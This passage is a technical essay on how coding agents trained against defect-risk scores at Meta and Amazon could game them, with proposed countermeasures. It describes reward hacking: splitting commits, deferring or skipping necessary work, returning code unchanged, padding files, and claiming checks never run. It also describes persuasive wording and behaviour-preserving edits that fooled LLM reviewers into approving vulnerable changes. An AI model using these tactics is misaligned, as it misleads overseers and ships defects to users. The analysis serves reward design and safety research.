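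One of Meta's models could give a change the same score whether or not the agent splits it. Before building their diff-level model, Mockus and colleagues scored each file by its earlier SEVs, past diffs, length, test coverage and importance to core services, and gave a diff the score of its riskiest file. None of these features depends on how much of the file the diff changes, so if the designer records them before the task begins and takes the maximum over all commits, the score is the same however the agent divides the work. The file-level model is modestly less accurate. With 27.3 percent of diffs held back, it would have caught 56 percent of SEVs, compared with 60.8 percent for the diff-level model. But any two attempts that edit the same files get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from it about how to edit them more safely.

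### Staying under a threshold

A threshold gives the agent a specific commit size to aim for. If the threshold in the example is 0.0125, the 400-line commit fails with a score of 0.02, but three commits of about 133 lines pass with scores just under 0.012 each. In general, the agent needs at least (p/τ)^(1/g) equal pieces, where τ is the threshold. Here that is 1.6² = 2.56, which rounds up to three.

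Sayedsalehi and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for the riskiest 30 percent of commits, which would catch 86.4 percent of the risky commits in their test set. That figure comes from commits whose developers were not trying to keep them out of the top 30 percent.

Whether some AI-written code gets human review now depends partly on a risk-score threshold. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had landed 331,720 diffs by the time of writing. Some of these come from RACER, an AI agent that follows preset prompts called runbooks. A diff from a trusted runbook can land without human review if its risk score is among the lowest 50 percent and it passes fixed rules and a review by a language model. For other AI sources, the limit is the lowest 20 percent.

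If Meta trained RACER on the risk score, some of RADAR's safeguards would limit splitting more than others. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs landed through RADAR, which limits how finely an agent can divide a large amount of work. A runbook must also have had no production incidents and a low revert rate over the past 60 days. Splitting wouldn't hide an incident, but it would lower the revert rate. If one task in 100 goes wrong and the team reverts one diff, the rate is 1 percent with one diff per task and 0.25 percent with four.

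Splitting also makes RADAR's results harder to interpret. Its diffs caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other diffs, but RADAR selects low-risk diffs, and any rate per diff falls when the same work is split into more diffs.

People also adjust their changes to get below the risk threshold. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial at Meta in which some high-risk diffs got an additional reviewer and a warning before landing. In that group, 9.56 percent more diffs ended below the high-risk threshold, and authors abandoned 13 percent more diffs. The researchers interpret the abandonments as caution. But abandoning a large diff and resubmitting it in pieces would also raise that figure, and the trial did not measure splitting.

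### Leaving the risky part for later

An agent can also split work over time by doing the safe part now and leaving the rest for another task. Suppose 100 of the 400 lines convert old records to a new format, and the tests don't check the conversion. Without those lines, the change scores 0.0173 instead of 0.02. Adding them in a later task scores 0.01. The two scores add up to more than 0.02, but GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so the incomplete attempt gets a higher reward than the complete one. If no later task includes the conversion, its risk never affects any reward.

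Waiting is a normal response to a risk gate. During three days of heavy traffic in July 2023, Meta's gate delayed 17 percent of diffs until the period ended, and Mockus and colleagues report no SEVs in those three days. This was a real benefit, since an outage then would have been unusually harmful. But the delayed diffs still had to land afterwards, and any failures they caused would not be counted in the three-day period. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* also warns that freezes at Prime Video cause pending changes to accumulate.

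### The case for small commits

Programmers have good reasons to prefer small changes, so a designer might want to reward some splitting. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2019 study that found review more effective on smaller changes and a 2017 study in which larger patches did worse on every measure of review effectiveness. It also quotes a developer who said they could not properly review more than 50 modified lines.

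Reviewers' limited attention is a likely reason. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that touched at least two files. The odds that a given file would receive a review comment fell by about 8.7 percent with each additional file, so a file in a ten-file pull request had roughly half the odds of one in a two-file pull request. The paper also cites an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64 percent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

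But more attention did not clearly lead to fewer defects. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to modify it did so in a bug-fixing commit. The bug rate was above 60 percent for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1 percent for those with ten, and above 59 percent for those with more than 20. They suggest that very small pull requests may give reviewers too little context. The measure is crude, since the later fix may concern an older bug, and size explained very little of the variation, but the result does not support the idea that the smallest changes are the safest.

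*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most of the problems that reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to understand and modify, rather than functional defects. Even a large improvement in review might therefore prevent only a small share of incidents.

The case for splitting is stronger when a commit is tangled, meaning it combines unrelated changes, such as a bug fix and a renaming. *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025) cites studies that found tangling in up to 15 percent of bug-fixing commits and up to 29 percent of revisions in open-source projects. If one part turns out to be faulty, a team that committed the parts separately can undo it and keep the other.

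Tangling also affects the predictor's training data. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that tangling adds noise to the defect-prediction data for 8 to 47 percent of bugs, but notes that some tangling, such as added documentation, is harmless. Pascarella, Palomba and Bacchelli's *Fine-Grained Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2019), a study of 160,515 commits in ten projects, found that almost 43 percent of defective commits contained both defective and clean files. If developers had split those commits by file, the share of defective commits would have fallen even though the number of defective files stayed the same.

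Most of the benefits for review disappear in training because nobody reads the thousands of attempts, yet the agent would still get a better score for making its work easier to review. A designer could use a language model as the reviewer, but would then need to check that it finds more defects in smaller pieces. *DeputyDev* (2025), a study of an AI review assistant, found that the assistant had its largest effect on review time for small pull requests, which doesn't show that it finds more defects in them. The study also notes that every pull request has a fixed overhead, mainly because the reviewer must switch context, so dividing one change into 20 pull requests adds that overhead 19 more times.

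Small commits are easier to test and revert even without a reviewer, but only if each commit works on its own. This is why Google defines a change for review as "one self-contained change". Cutting a patch every 100 lines can leave the project unable to compile between commits. A designer can run the build and tests after every commit and reject the whole attempt if any of them fails. This rules out careless splits, but an agent can still lower its mean score by making more small commits that each pass.

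### Scoring the net diff

The simplest remedy is to ignore the commits and score the net diff once, which is the difference between the project before the task and the project after it. In the example, the score is 0.02 however many commits the agent makes. The order of the commits doesn't affect the score either, and neither do edits that the agent later undoes. In the GRPO example above, all four attempts would get an advantage of zero.

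This only works if the predictor's other inputs also don't depend on the commits. Meta's regression counts the diffs an author has landed before, so an agent that submits 20 small diffs could raise its apparent experience by 20. The designer should record such features at the start of the task. If the predictor needs a title or message, that text should come from a source the agent doesn't control.

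Net diffs can be unusually large, so the designer can retrain the predictor on whole tasks. This means combining past commits that belong to the same issue or pull request, and labelling the combined change defective if any of those commits was defective. This leaves fewer training examples, but they match what the agent will produce.

Scoring only the net diff also misses problems in intermediate states. If a team releases each commit separately, a broken second commit can cause an outage even though the fourth repairs it. Running the tests after every commit would catch some of these cases. A designer who wants well-organized commits would need to assess their organization separately, since neat and messy histories with the same net diff get the same score.

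The remaining weakness is the boundary between tasks. If the agent can create follow-up tasks, or if a coordinating agent divides a project among others, splitting tasks lowers the score per task exactly as splitting commits did. One response is to keep a fixed starting point and charge each task for the increase in the score of the cumulative diff:

p(Dₖ) − p(Dₖ₋₁)

Here Dₖ is everything changed from the starting point to the end of task k. Four 100-line tasks would receive penalties of 0.0100, 0.0041, 0.0032 and 0.0027, for the same 0.02 total as one 400-line task. But all attempts at task k start from the same state, so p(Dₖ₋₁) is a constant that GRPO cancels, and an attempt that leaves 100 lines for later still gets the lower risk score. To remove that advantage, the designer would have to treat the whole series of tasks as one attempt, with a single reward at the end. That would slow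 training and make it harder to tell which task had raised the risk.

It is easier for the designer to set the task boundaries and write tests for everything each task requires, so that an attempt fails if it postpones converting old records. But tests catch only the omissions that somebody anticipated.

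## Touching fewer files and avoiding risky ones

An agent can also lower its risk score by changing which files it edits for a task. Among attempts at the same task, a score like Meta's is lower for those that edit fewer files and avoid files with earlier SEVs.

### A function with callers in six files

Suppose a shop's software has a function, convert(amount, currency), that uses today's exchange rate. The task is to add a date as a third input, so that every caller converts at the rate on the day of purchase. Six files call the function. One of them, billing.py, caused an incident last year. The training tests check only refunds.py.

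Take a made-up predictor that gives p = 0.004 × √(number of files), doubled if any of those files has had an incident. Here are five attempts that all pass the tests:

| Attempt | Files edited | Risk p | GRPO advantage | Callers with the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete edit: the function, six callers and a test file | 8 | 0.0226 | −1.31 | 0 |
| The same without new tests | 7 | 0.0212 | −1.13 | 0 |
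| Callers left unchanged: the date is optional and only refunds.py supplies it | 2 | 0.0057 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Wrapper: a new file adjusts the result of the old function, and only refunds.py uses it | 2 | 0.0057 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Copied code: refunds.py gets its own version of the function | 1 | 0.0040 | 0.95 | 5 |

The complete edit gets the lowest advantage. Reducing λ, the weight on risk, doesn't help when every attempt in the group passes, because λ then cancels.

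Because the date is optional, it is hard to notice that the other five callers were left unchanged. They still run, using today's rate. If the date were required, they would crash or the project would fail to compile, and somebody would find the omission sooner.

The wrapper can score better than the table shows. If the tests call it directly, the agent doesn't need to edit refunds.py, so the diff only creates new files. Meta's regression has a feature for such diffs. A new file also has no earlier SEVs, and its author counts as its original creator.

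When code is copied, a developer may later fix a bug in one copy and miss the other. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found such inconsistent updates to be a major source of defects.

Leaving out tests breaks nothing immediately, but it removes protection against later mistakes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) injected 1,962 small bugs into code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68.1 percent of the bugs, including 22.7 percent of those that the benchmark's tests missed. But SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so an agent trained on that grading loses no reward by leaving tests out.

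Some of these shortcuts are normal engineering. A team may keep the old signature working and move callers over one at a time, which makes an outage on any given day less likely. But the agent gets no reward for coming back to move the other five callers.

The earlier incident in billing.py gives the agent a separate reason to avoid that file, even if it updates all the others. It could leave billing.py alone and correct the amounts in whatever code receives them. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, lists this as a "wrong-layer fix", in which a patch modifies outputs instead of inputs. The next fix often belongs in a file with past incidents, so a penalty for touching such files can keep agents away from the code that most needs work.

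### The empty change

An empty change can't introduce a defect, so an accurate predictor should give it the lowest possible risk score. The score measures only what a change might break, so the task reward has to detect any work the agent didn't do.

If the designer counts the risk score only when every test passes, an empty change earns nothing, as long as at least one test fails on the original code. Partial credit weakens this protection. In a project with 200 tests, where three check the new behaviour, an empty change passes 98.5 percent. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training program-repair models, gives partial credit to any patch that applies cleanly and subtracts a penalty for its size. A one-line patch that fixes nothing would get that credit and almost no size penalty.

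The closest published experiment comes from Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, to make smaller edits to functions in the language Rust. The reward was the product of two parts:

R = 1 / (1 + 0.33 Dₘ/Dₕ) × (0.2b + 0.4p₁ + 0.4p₂)

Dₘ is the size of the model's edit and Dₕ is the size of the developer's edit, both calculated as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). In the second part, b is 1 if the code compiles, p₁ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p₂ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

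A perfect edit the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 1/1.33 ≈ 0.75. Unchanged code that still compiles gets almost the full size reward and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 from the second part, which combine to about 0.6. So doing nothing can earn 80 percent of the reward for a perfect edit, about the same as a correct edit with 1.4 times as many changed lines and characters as the developer's.

After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.94 percent of cases, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the reward for small edits. When it renamed an identifier, it also often failed to update the rest of the function, a smaller version of leaving callers unchanged. Returning the code unchanged didn't always work, because the rest of the project had already changed around the function. In the evaluation, the unchanged code compiled only 19 to 37 percent of the time, depending on which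 model had written it.

Training also had clear benefits. Edits shrank by about half, and for each of the four other models in the study, more of the edits to that model's code passed every test. Withholding the reward until the previously failing tests passed might have kept these gains without rewarding the model for doing nothing.

Even under a strict pass-or-fail test reward, an agent could leave out many pieces of a correct fix, at least one at a time, and still get full reward. Goel and colleagues took developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified, removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. The tests still passed for 33 percent of the blocks. With a stricter check that also compared the code's behaviour on extra inputs, only 3 percent of the blocks looked unnecessary.

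A pull request's description can list work that the agent never did, so reviewers can't rely on it to catch skipped work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found descriptions with such "phantom changes" and advises reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty.

### Adding files to hide a complex one

Some predictors could reward the opposite trick. To score a commit that edits several files, the Prime Video predictor averages the features over those files. An agent could therefore hide one complex file among trivial ones:

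- One file with a complexity of 60 has an average of 60.
- That file plus five files with a complexity of 2 has an average of (60 + 5 × 2) / 6 ≈ 11.7.

This is an inference from the published design, and nobody appears to have tested it. The number of edited files is also a feature and would rise from one to six, but the predictor seems to depend little on it. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* reports that removing all the features for the extent of a change, including the file count, barely changed the F1 score (0.848 compared with 0.846). Removing the features for code structure, including complexity, lowered it to 0.781.

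The predictor is made of decision trees, so a lower average complexity wouldn't always lower the risk score. Using the highest complexity among the files would stop the dilution, since adding trivial files wouldn't change a maximum of 60. Editing a complex function and its six simple callers would then get the same complexity value as editing the function alone, so this feature wouldn't discourage the agent from updating the callers.

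### What agents leave out today

Agents now tend to edit too much. Goel and colleagues studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models and found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11 percent of the blocks of code in an average patch were unnecessary for passing the tests, but 89 percent of those blocks changed the program's behaviour.

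An agent can edit many files without finishing the work in them. *SWE-sweep* (2026) tested whether agents could find and fix bugs across a whole project. Of the files that needed fixes, the model Sol had edited 6.2 percent after 140 actions but had fixed every bug in only 1.7 percent. Depending on the model, only 17.3 to 27.9 percent of the files in submitted patches were relevant to the bugs.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 15 of 600 rejected agent pull requests to incomplete implementations and 19 to incorrect ones. The first count probably understates omissions, because a reviewer who doesn't notice a missing caller would have no reason to reject the change.

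To measure duplication, Huang and colleagues compared each new function in 617 pull requests to the crewAI project with the functions already there. They used a model that represents code as vectors, so it can match functions that do the same thing but are written differently. The average similarity score for the most redundant function in a pull request was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans. The data come from one project, and similar code isn't always needless duplication.

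Refactoring that agents skip is harder to measure. In a larger set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that agents removed an average of 16.6 lines of code and humans removed 25.5, but they don't mark the difference as statistically significant. Fewer removals could mean that agents add code beside old code instead of replacing it, or just that they get different tasks.

None of these measurements comes from agents known to have trained on a risk score. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may favour code that looks helpful over code that reuses existing functions, but they didn't test this.

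There is direct evidence that a reward for correctness alone makes edits larger. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair code in Verilog, a language for designing hardware:

| Model | Correct repairs | Correct and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 68.4% | 8.5% |
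| Trained with a penalty on edit size | 68.7% | 68.1% |

An agent that starts out editing too much could improve under a risk score before it begins to leave out necessary work. Ke and colleagues applied their penalty only to correct repairs, and only when the share of correct attempts at the same problem reached a threshold. Even so, with the threshold at 80 percent, raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the share of Python repairs that were correct from 91.2 to 88.8 percent.

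### Detecting missing work

In the currency example, the most direct remedy is a hidden test for each of the six callers. To check these tests, a designer can take a complete solution, undo the edit to one caller at a time and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they don't cover that caller.

The tests an agent can see are a poor guide to which parts of a patch are necessary. Goel and colleagues removed every block of code from agents' patches that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests. This is roughly what an agent would learn to do if its reward favoured the smallest change that passes the visible tests. More than half of the removed blocks were necessary, and 10.9 percent of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. Most of the mistakes involved behaviour that none of the visible tests checked.

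A designer who has a reference solution can also penalize only the risk above it:

penalty = λ × max(0, p − p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference solution's risk score. If the complete edit is the reference, all five attempts in the example have a penalty of zero, so the agent no longer gains by skipping callers. An attempt that needlessly rewrites 20 files still gets a penalty. The maximum is needed because GRPO would cancel a plain subtraction of p_ref. However, the score no longer helps the agent find a solution safer than the reference.

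Some evidence suggests that comparing edits to a reference works for small repairs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted bugs into short functions, so they knew the smallest fix. A failed repair got a reward of −0.2, and a successful one got 0.1 minus its excess size relative to that fix. The model fixed 78.2 percent of bugs of kinds it hadn't trained on, compared with 73.5 percent when the reward was for correctness alone. The average excess fell from 0.189 to 0.050. But a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 got a lower reward than a failure, which would be a bad rule for changes that can legitimately take several forms.

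*AiXapply* (2026) penalizes both missing edits and side effects, but penalizes side effects more heavily. This suits its task, merging a given edit into a file, because there is one correct result. A signature change, however, has many correct solutions, some of which touch different files from the reference.

Where there is no reference, the designer can list the files that contain callers and reject any attempt that leaves one out. The list should allow other edits that the main change needs, such as imports, helper functions and type definitions, which *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) doesn't count as extra. But a fixed list would reject a good solution that makes some of the callers unnecessary.

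The agent can satisfy such a list by adding a comment to each file. Microsoft had a similar problem when it trained a model to suggest edits in a code editor. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a bonus for suggestions with several edits and a penalty for those with only one. Although the bonus applied only when a language model rated the suggestion highly, the trained models learned to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments. In an offline test, the median acceptance rate was 30.7 percent for nine models trained with the bonus and 34.4 percent for nine trained without it, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

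To block pointless edits, a designer can give credit for a caller only if undoing the agent's edit to it makes a hidden test fail. Adding only a comment would then earn no credit. The check requires an extra test run for every caller in every attempt, so 16 attempts at the currency task would need up to 96 more runs.

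## Imitating the style and wording of low-risk changes

Two attempts can edit the same lines of the same files, behave identically when run, and still get different risk scores if the predictor takes text as input, as Meta's language models do with the title, test plan and code. The agent writes all of that text, so it can lower the risk score by making a change look like the safe changes in the training data.

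| What the agent writes | Why it may have gone with safe changes | How it can appear without added safety |
|---|---|---|
| A title such as "Fix typo in log message" | Trivial changes rarely break anything | The title understates what the change does |
| A long test plan | Careful engineers run more checks | The agent lists checks it never ran |
| Familiar idioms | Routine code has many working precedents | The agent copies a standard pattern into a place where it doesn't fit |
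| Extra guards, such as a check for missing values | Missing checks often cause crashes | The guard silently skips bad records |
| Comments and clean formatting | Authors who tidy their code may also check its logic | A formatting tool tidies faulty code in seconds |

Guards are the hardest of these to judge, because some do prevent failures. Suppose a payment record has no currency. An unguarded program crashes and somebody investigates, but if a guard skips the record, the program keeps running and the shop never collects the money. A predictor that associates guards with safety may score the guarded version as less risky.

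### How much code models use the meaning of an edit

A predictor that tracked what an edit does would be harder to fool by imitating the style and wording of low-risk changes. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether predictors even use the direction of an edit, meaning which code is old and which is new.

The labels come from reverts, commits that undo an earlier commit, in 22 large C and C++ projects. Only changes to a single function were kept. GPT-4o judged three times whether each revert message described a real defect, and requiring all three votes to agree left 3,164 defective changes out of 6,257 candidates. The clean changes come from the same projects and periods. Any whose function soon needed a revert or bug fix were rejected, and a similar vote left 10,268. In a manual check of 100 defective labels, 92 were correct, a much better rate than SZZ achieves.

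Nam and colleagues then fine-tuned four code models: CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and Qwen2.5. The first three have between 125 and 220 million parameters, and Qwen2.5 has 7 billion. They tried five ways of presenting a change, with ten training runs for each. CodeBERT, the smallest model, had the best average F1, at 0.397.

The study swapped the old and new code in each change to test whether a predictor uses the direction of an edit. In its example, the original change fixes a null-pointer crash by replacing `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)`, so the program uses the pointer p only when it points to something. The swapped version contains the same text but removes the check and brings the crash back. A predictor that used the direction of the edit should score the swapped version as riskier.

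They ran four distortions on CodeBERT and Qwen2.5:

| Distortion | Applied in | CodeBERT's F1 | Qwen2.5's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers for modified lines moved to random places | Training and testing | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Old and new function swapped in half of the cases | Testing only | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Tags for added and deleted lines reversed | Testing only | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
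| Added and deleted blocks swapped in half of the cases | Training and testing | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

The largest drop in F1 was 0.0126, when Qwen2.5 was given reversed tags. Swapping old and new code changed F1 by less than 0.002 in either model. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues that remain after the distortion.

This conclusion is plausible, but the models' accuracy was already too low to fall much. About 24 percent of the changes are defective, so a rule that flags every change would get an F1 of 0.38, higher than any of Qwen2.5's scores. Nam and colleagues reply that even a weak model should get worse when the logic of an edit is reversed, but that holds only if the model had learned something about the logic. The two distortions that were also applied in training show only that a model can do equally well without the information they distort.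 F1 can also stay the same while individual scores rise and fall, and a reward depends on individual scores.

Another of their results is more informative about using the score as a reward. CodeBERT ranked changes somewhat better than chance even when it got only the finished function, with no sign of what had changed. The area under the precision-recall curve, the usual measure of ranking for rare classes, would be about 0.24 for a random ranking. It was 0.31 with the finished function alone and 0.33 with the tagged diff, so about three quarters of the improvement over chance was available without knowing what the edit was. Attempts at the same task often edit the same function, and much of that function's text will be the same in all of them.

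The study covers only single-function edits in C and C++, many of them from Linux and Chromium. Its models are old and small by current standards, and their input did not include commit messages. The results may not apply to Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, which did much better on Meta's own data.

Nearly two thirds of the clean changes in ReDef are themselves bug fixes, so a predictor could partly succeed just by recognizing what a fix looks like. Earlier data sets for predicting security vulnerabilities contained only commits that introduced vulnerabilities and commits that fixed them. When Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, added the ordinary commits from Linux, the average area under the precision-recall curve for eight predictors fell from 0.805 to 0.016. Much of this fall is expected because commits that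 introduce vulnerabilities are far rarer in the full data, where a random ranking would score about 0.005, compared with 0.53 on the curated data. But JIT-Fine, the best existing predictor on the curated data, also scored 0.005 on the full Linux data, no better than chance.

### Style as a warning sign at Prime Video

Amazon's Prime Video team deliberately built style into its predictor. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* describes how the team started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract the code reviews responsible. The team kept the 40 software packages with the most such reviews, which yielded 149 risky commits. It then added 2,831 other commits, for a total of 2,980, of which one in 20 was risky, as in production.

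The predictor uses 28 features in three groups. One covers code structure, such as complexity, nesting depth and number of functions. Another covers the size of the change, such as lines added and files touched. The third, "qualitative" group contains the type of change (adaptive, corrective, perfective or preventive), which Claude infers from the commit message, and counts of style violations in categories such as naming, import order and whitespace. Standard checking tools produce these counts, and the system averages them over the files in a commit, as it does with complexity.

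The team then retrained its best classifier on subsets of the features:

| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Style violations and change type only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |
| Size only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| All except style violations and change type | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |

Style and change type alone predict incidents much better than size alone. Some of this predictive power may reflect real causes, because the style tools also flag questionable coding practices and overly complex code. But problems with whitespace and import order hardly ever cause an outage. They more likely accompany something that does, such as a rushed author or an old, neglected package.

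Suppose commits to an old package have 12 style violations on average and cause an incident 10 percent of the time, while commits to a new package have 2 violations on average and cause one 1 percent of the time. Within each package, violations are unrelated to incidents. A predictor that uses only the number of violations will predict a risk of 10 percent for a commit with 12 violations and 1 percent for a commit with 2. An agent working on the old package can run a formatting tool to reduce a commit's violations from 12 to 2, which lowers the predicted risk to 1 percent without changing the real risk of 10 percent.

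This is a realistic concern because of how the team selected its data. The risky commits all came from the packages with the most incidents, so if the other commits came from a wider range of packages, a commit's style could partly identify its package. Recognizing packages can't fully explain the method's performance, since it also reached an F1 of 0.771 on the public ApacheJIT data, where nobody had selected packages by their incidents. The study does not report how much style contributes to that score.

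The team also split the commits at random instead of by date. In ten-fold cross-validation, they trained the model on nine tenths of the commits, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. The model could therefore learn from later commits to a package and be tested on earlier ones. In production it would have only past commits to learn from, and the habits that indicate a risky package this year may not do so next year. The team leaves a chronological test to future work.

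### Small edits that change a predictor's output

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested whether small edits that preserve a program's behaviour can mislead models that suggest function names or detect certain kinds of bugs. Edits chosen to work against a particular model changed its prediction in up to 94 percent of cases.

Edits reduce a model's performance less when they are not chosen to fool it. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, applied 11 behaviour-preserving edits, such as renaming a function or adding whitespace, to the test data of six vulnerability predictors. On average, accuracy fell by 0.025 on one data set and F1 by 0.043 on another. The same predictors reached up to 70 percent accuracy on ordinary test data but did worse than random guessing at telling vulnerable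 functions from their patched versions.

Such edits also work against larger models. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* that the edits could hide 87 to almost 100 percent of the vulnerabilities that five language models had correctly detected, and 44 percent of those that GPT-5-mini had detected.

The text around code also affects whether a model flags it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models identical code with either reassuring or alarming context, and measured the difference in how often they flagged it. Changing the wording of the task made an average difference of 33.2 percent, adding an earlier verdict on the code 23.5 percent, and changing the stated author 18.4 percent. In training, the designer sets the task wording and the author, but the agent can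 supply an earlier verdict by writing "security scan found no issues" in its test plan. Context had more effect on vulnerabilities that require reasoning about the code than on those with an obvious textual pattern. This is a concern for a risk score, which is meant to catch the defects that simpler checks miss.

A few words inside the code can have a similar effect. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge whether short programs were correct. GPT-4o recognized 63.1 percent of the incorrect Python programs, but only 51.0 percent after the researchers added a comment saying "correct code". For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure fell from 83.5 to 58.1 percent. Adding eight unused functions also reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate from 63.5 to 46.7 percent. Padding would probably backfire against a predictor that penalizes long changes, so the tricks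 an agent learns will depend on the predictor.

Stronger models are less swayed by simple assurances that code is safe. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) had six models look for vulnerabilities in real files, with and without a statement that the code had none. The statement lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2 to 3.6 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 95.7 to 88.8 percent. Opus's rates were high partly because it flagged most files, including 88 percent of those in which developers had already patched the vulnerability. Many of those alerts pointed to other real bugs.

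Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two automated review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. Stock phrases claiming expertise or correctness gave almost no advantage and sometimes drew more scrutiny. But when a language model kept revising the text in response to the tools' objections, the tools eventually approved 32 of the 33 changes.

Reinforcement learning is also a search guided by feedback. The revision experiment allowed at most 11 reviews for each of 33 vulnerabilities, or 363 in total. SWE-RL's training setup makes 512 attempts in a single step, and a risk score would grade them all. The agent gets a number instead of written objections, and training can only reinforce wording that the agent already writes occasionally. The agent is therefore more likely to settle on natural-sounding phrases and habits than on strange strings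 of characters, and a reviewer would find these phrases and habits harder to notice.

These experiments tested vulnerability detectors and judges of correctness. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a defect-risk score in production, so it is unknown how much an agent could lower such a score through wording alone.

### Removing wording and formatting

The most direct remedy is to hide the agent's wording from the predictor. In the review experiment, blanking the description let the tools catch 16 of the 32 changes they had approved. With the commit message and code comments also removed, they caught 12 of the other 16. The last four had passed even without persuasive text.

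Telling the model to ignore the wording is less effective. Shahriar and colleagues found that standard instructions to do so did not stop their attack. Moon and colleagues had a judge write test cases before giving its verdict, which made it somewhat less sensitive to irrelevant edits but lowered its accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6 to 66.75 percent.

Hiding text also weakens the predictor. *A study on the impact of pre-trained model on Just-In-Time defect prediction* (2023) reports that accuracy, precision and F1 all fell when its predictors were not given the commit message. The drop may not be large. The Prime Video paper cites tests in which DeepJIT, an earlier neural predictor, achieved 85 to 90 percent of the full model's performance with code features alone.

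Withholding the agent's wording from the predictor probably does less harm when the score is a reward than when it is a gate. Much of the useful information in a title is about the kind of task, for example whether a change updates documentation or replaces a payment system. Attempts at one task share that information, so it does little to distinguish between them. A designer can keep it by giving every attempt the title of the original issue. A designer can also remove the agent's comments and have a separate model describe each diff in neutral terms. The predictor would then have to train on descriptions from the same model, because they would not resemble the human messages in its original data.

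Before scoring, the designer can run every attempt through the same formatting tool, delete the comments and give local variables standard names. The predictor needs to be trained on code processed the same way, since renaming parameters and deleting comments were among the edits Risse and Böhme used to test their predictors. At Prime Video, removing the features for style violations and change type lowered F1 from 0.846 to 0.832, a small loss if those features are the easiest to game. Deleting comments also hides honest warnings, such as a note that the code doesn't handle leap years.

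None of this removes familiar idioms or extra guards, because they are part of what the program does. Guards are better checked with a hidden test that supplies invalid input and passes only if the program reports an error. In the payment example, the guard that silently skips the record would fail that test.

### Verifying the test plan

Comparing the test plan with the agent's command log catches invented checks, but not weak ones. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. The agents modified tests in 49.6 percent of the pull requests that changed code. When they did, the tests increased the share of changed code that was covered, meaning executed by tests, in 35.9 percent of the Java cases and 22.5 percent of the Python cases. Coverage may already have been good in some of the remaining cases, but the presence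 of new tests is still weak evidence that an agent has tested its change.

The designer can instead replace the plan's text with measurements: which commands ran, whether they passed, and how many of the changed lines they executed. Longer or more confident wording then no longer raises the reward. But a test can execute a line without checking its result, so an agent could raise coverage with tests that check nothing. To detect this, the designer can insert small bugs into the changed code, as Goel and colleagues did, and count how many the agent's tests catch.

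Verifying a test plan without changing its text need not lower the predictor's accuracy on human changes. Replacing the text with measurements might, because human test plans often describe manual checks, such as clicking through a page, that leave no record in a command log. Retraining the predictor would also require the same measurements for past changes. If those are unavailable, it is simpler to drop the test plan from the risk score and reward the measured tests separately.

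### Training on pairs that differ only in style

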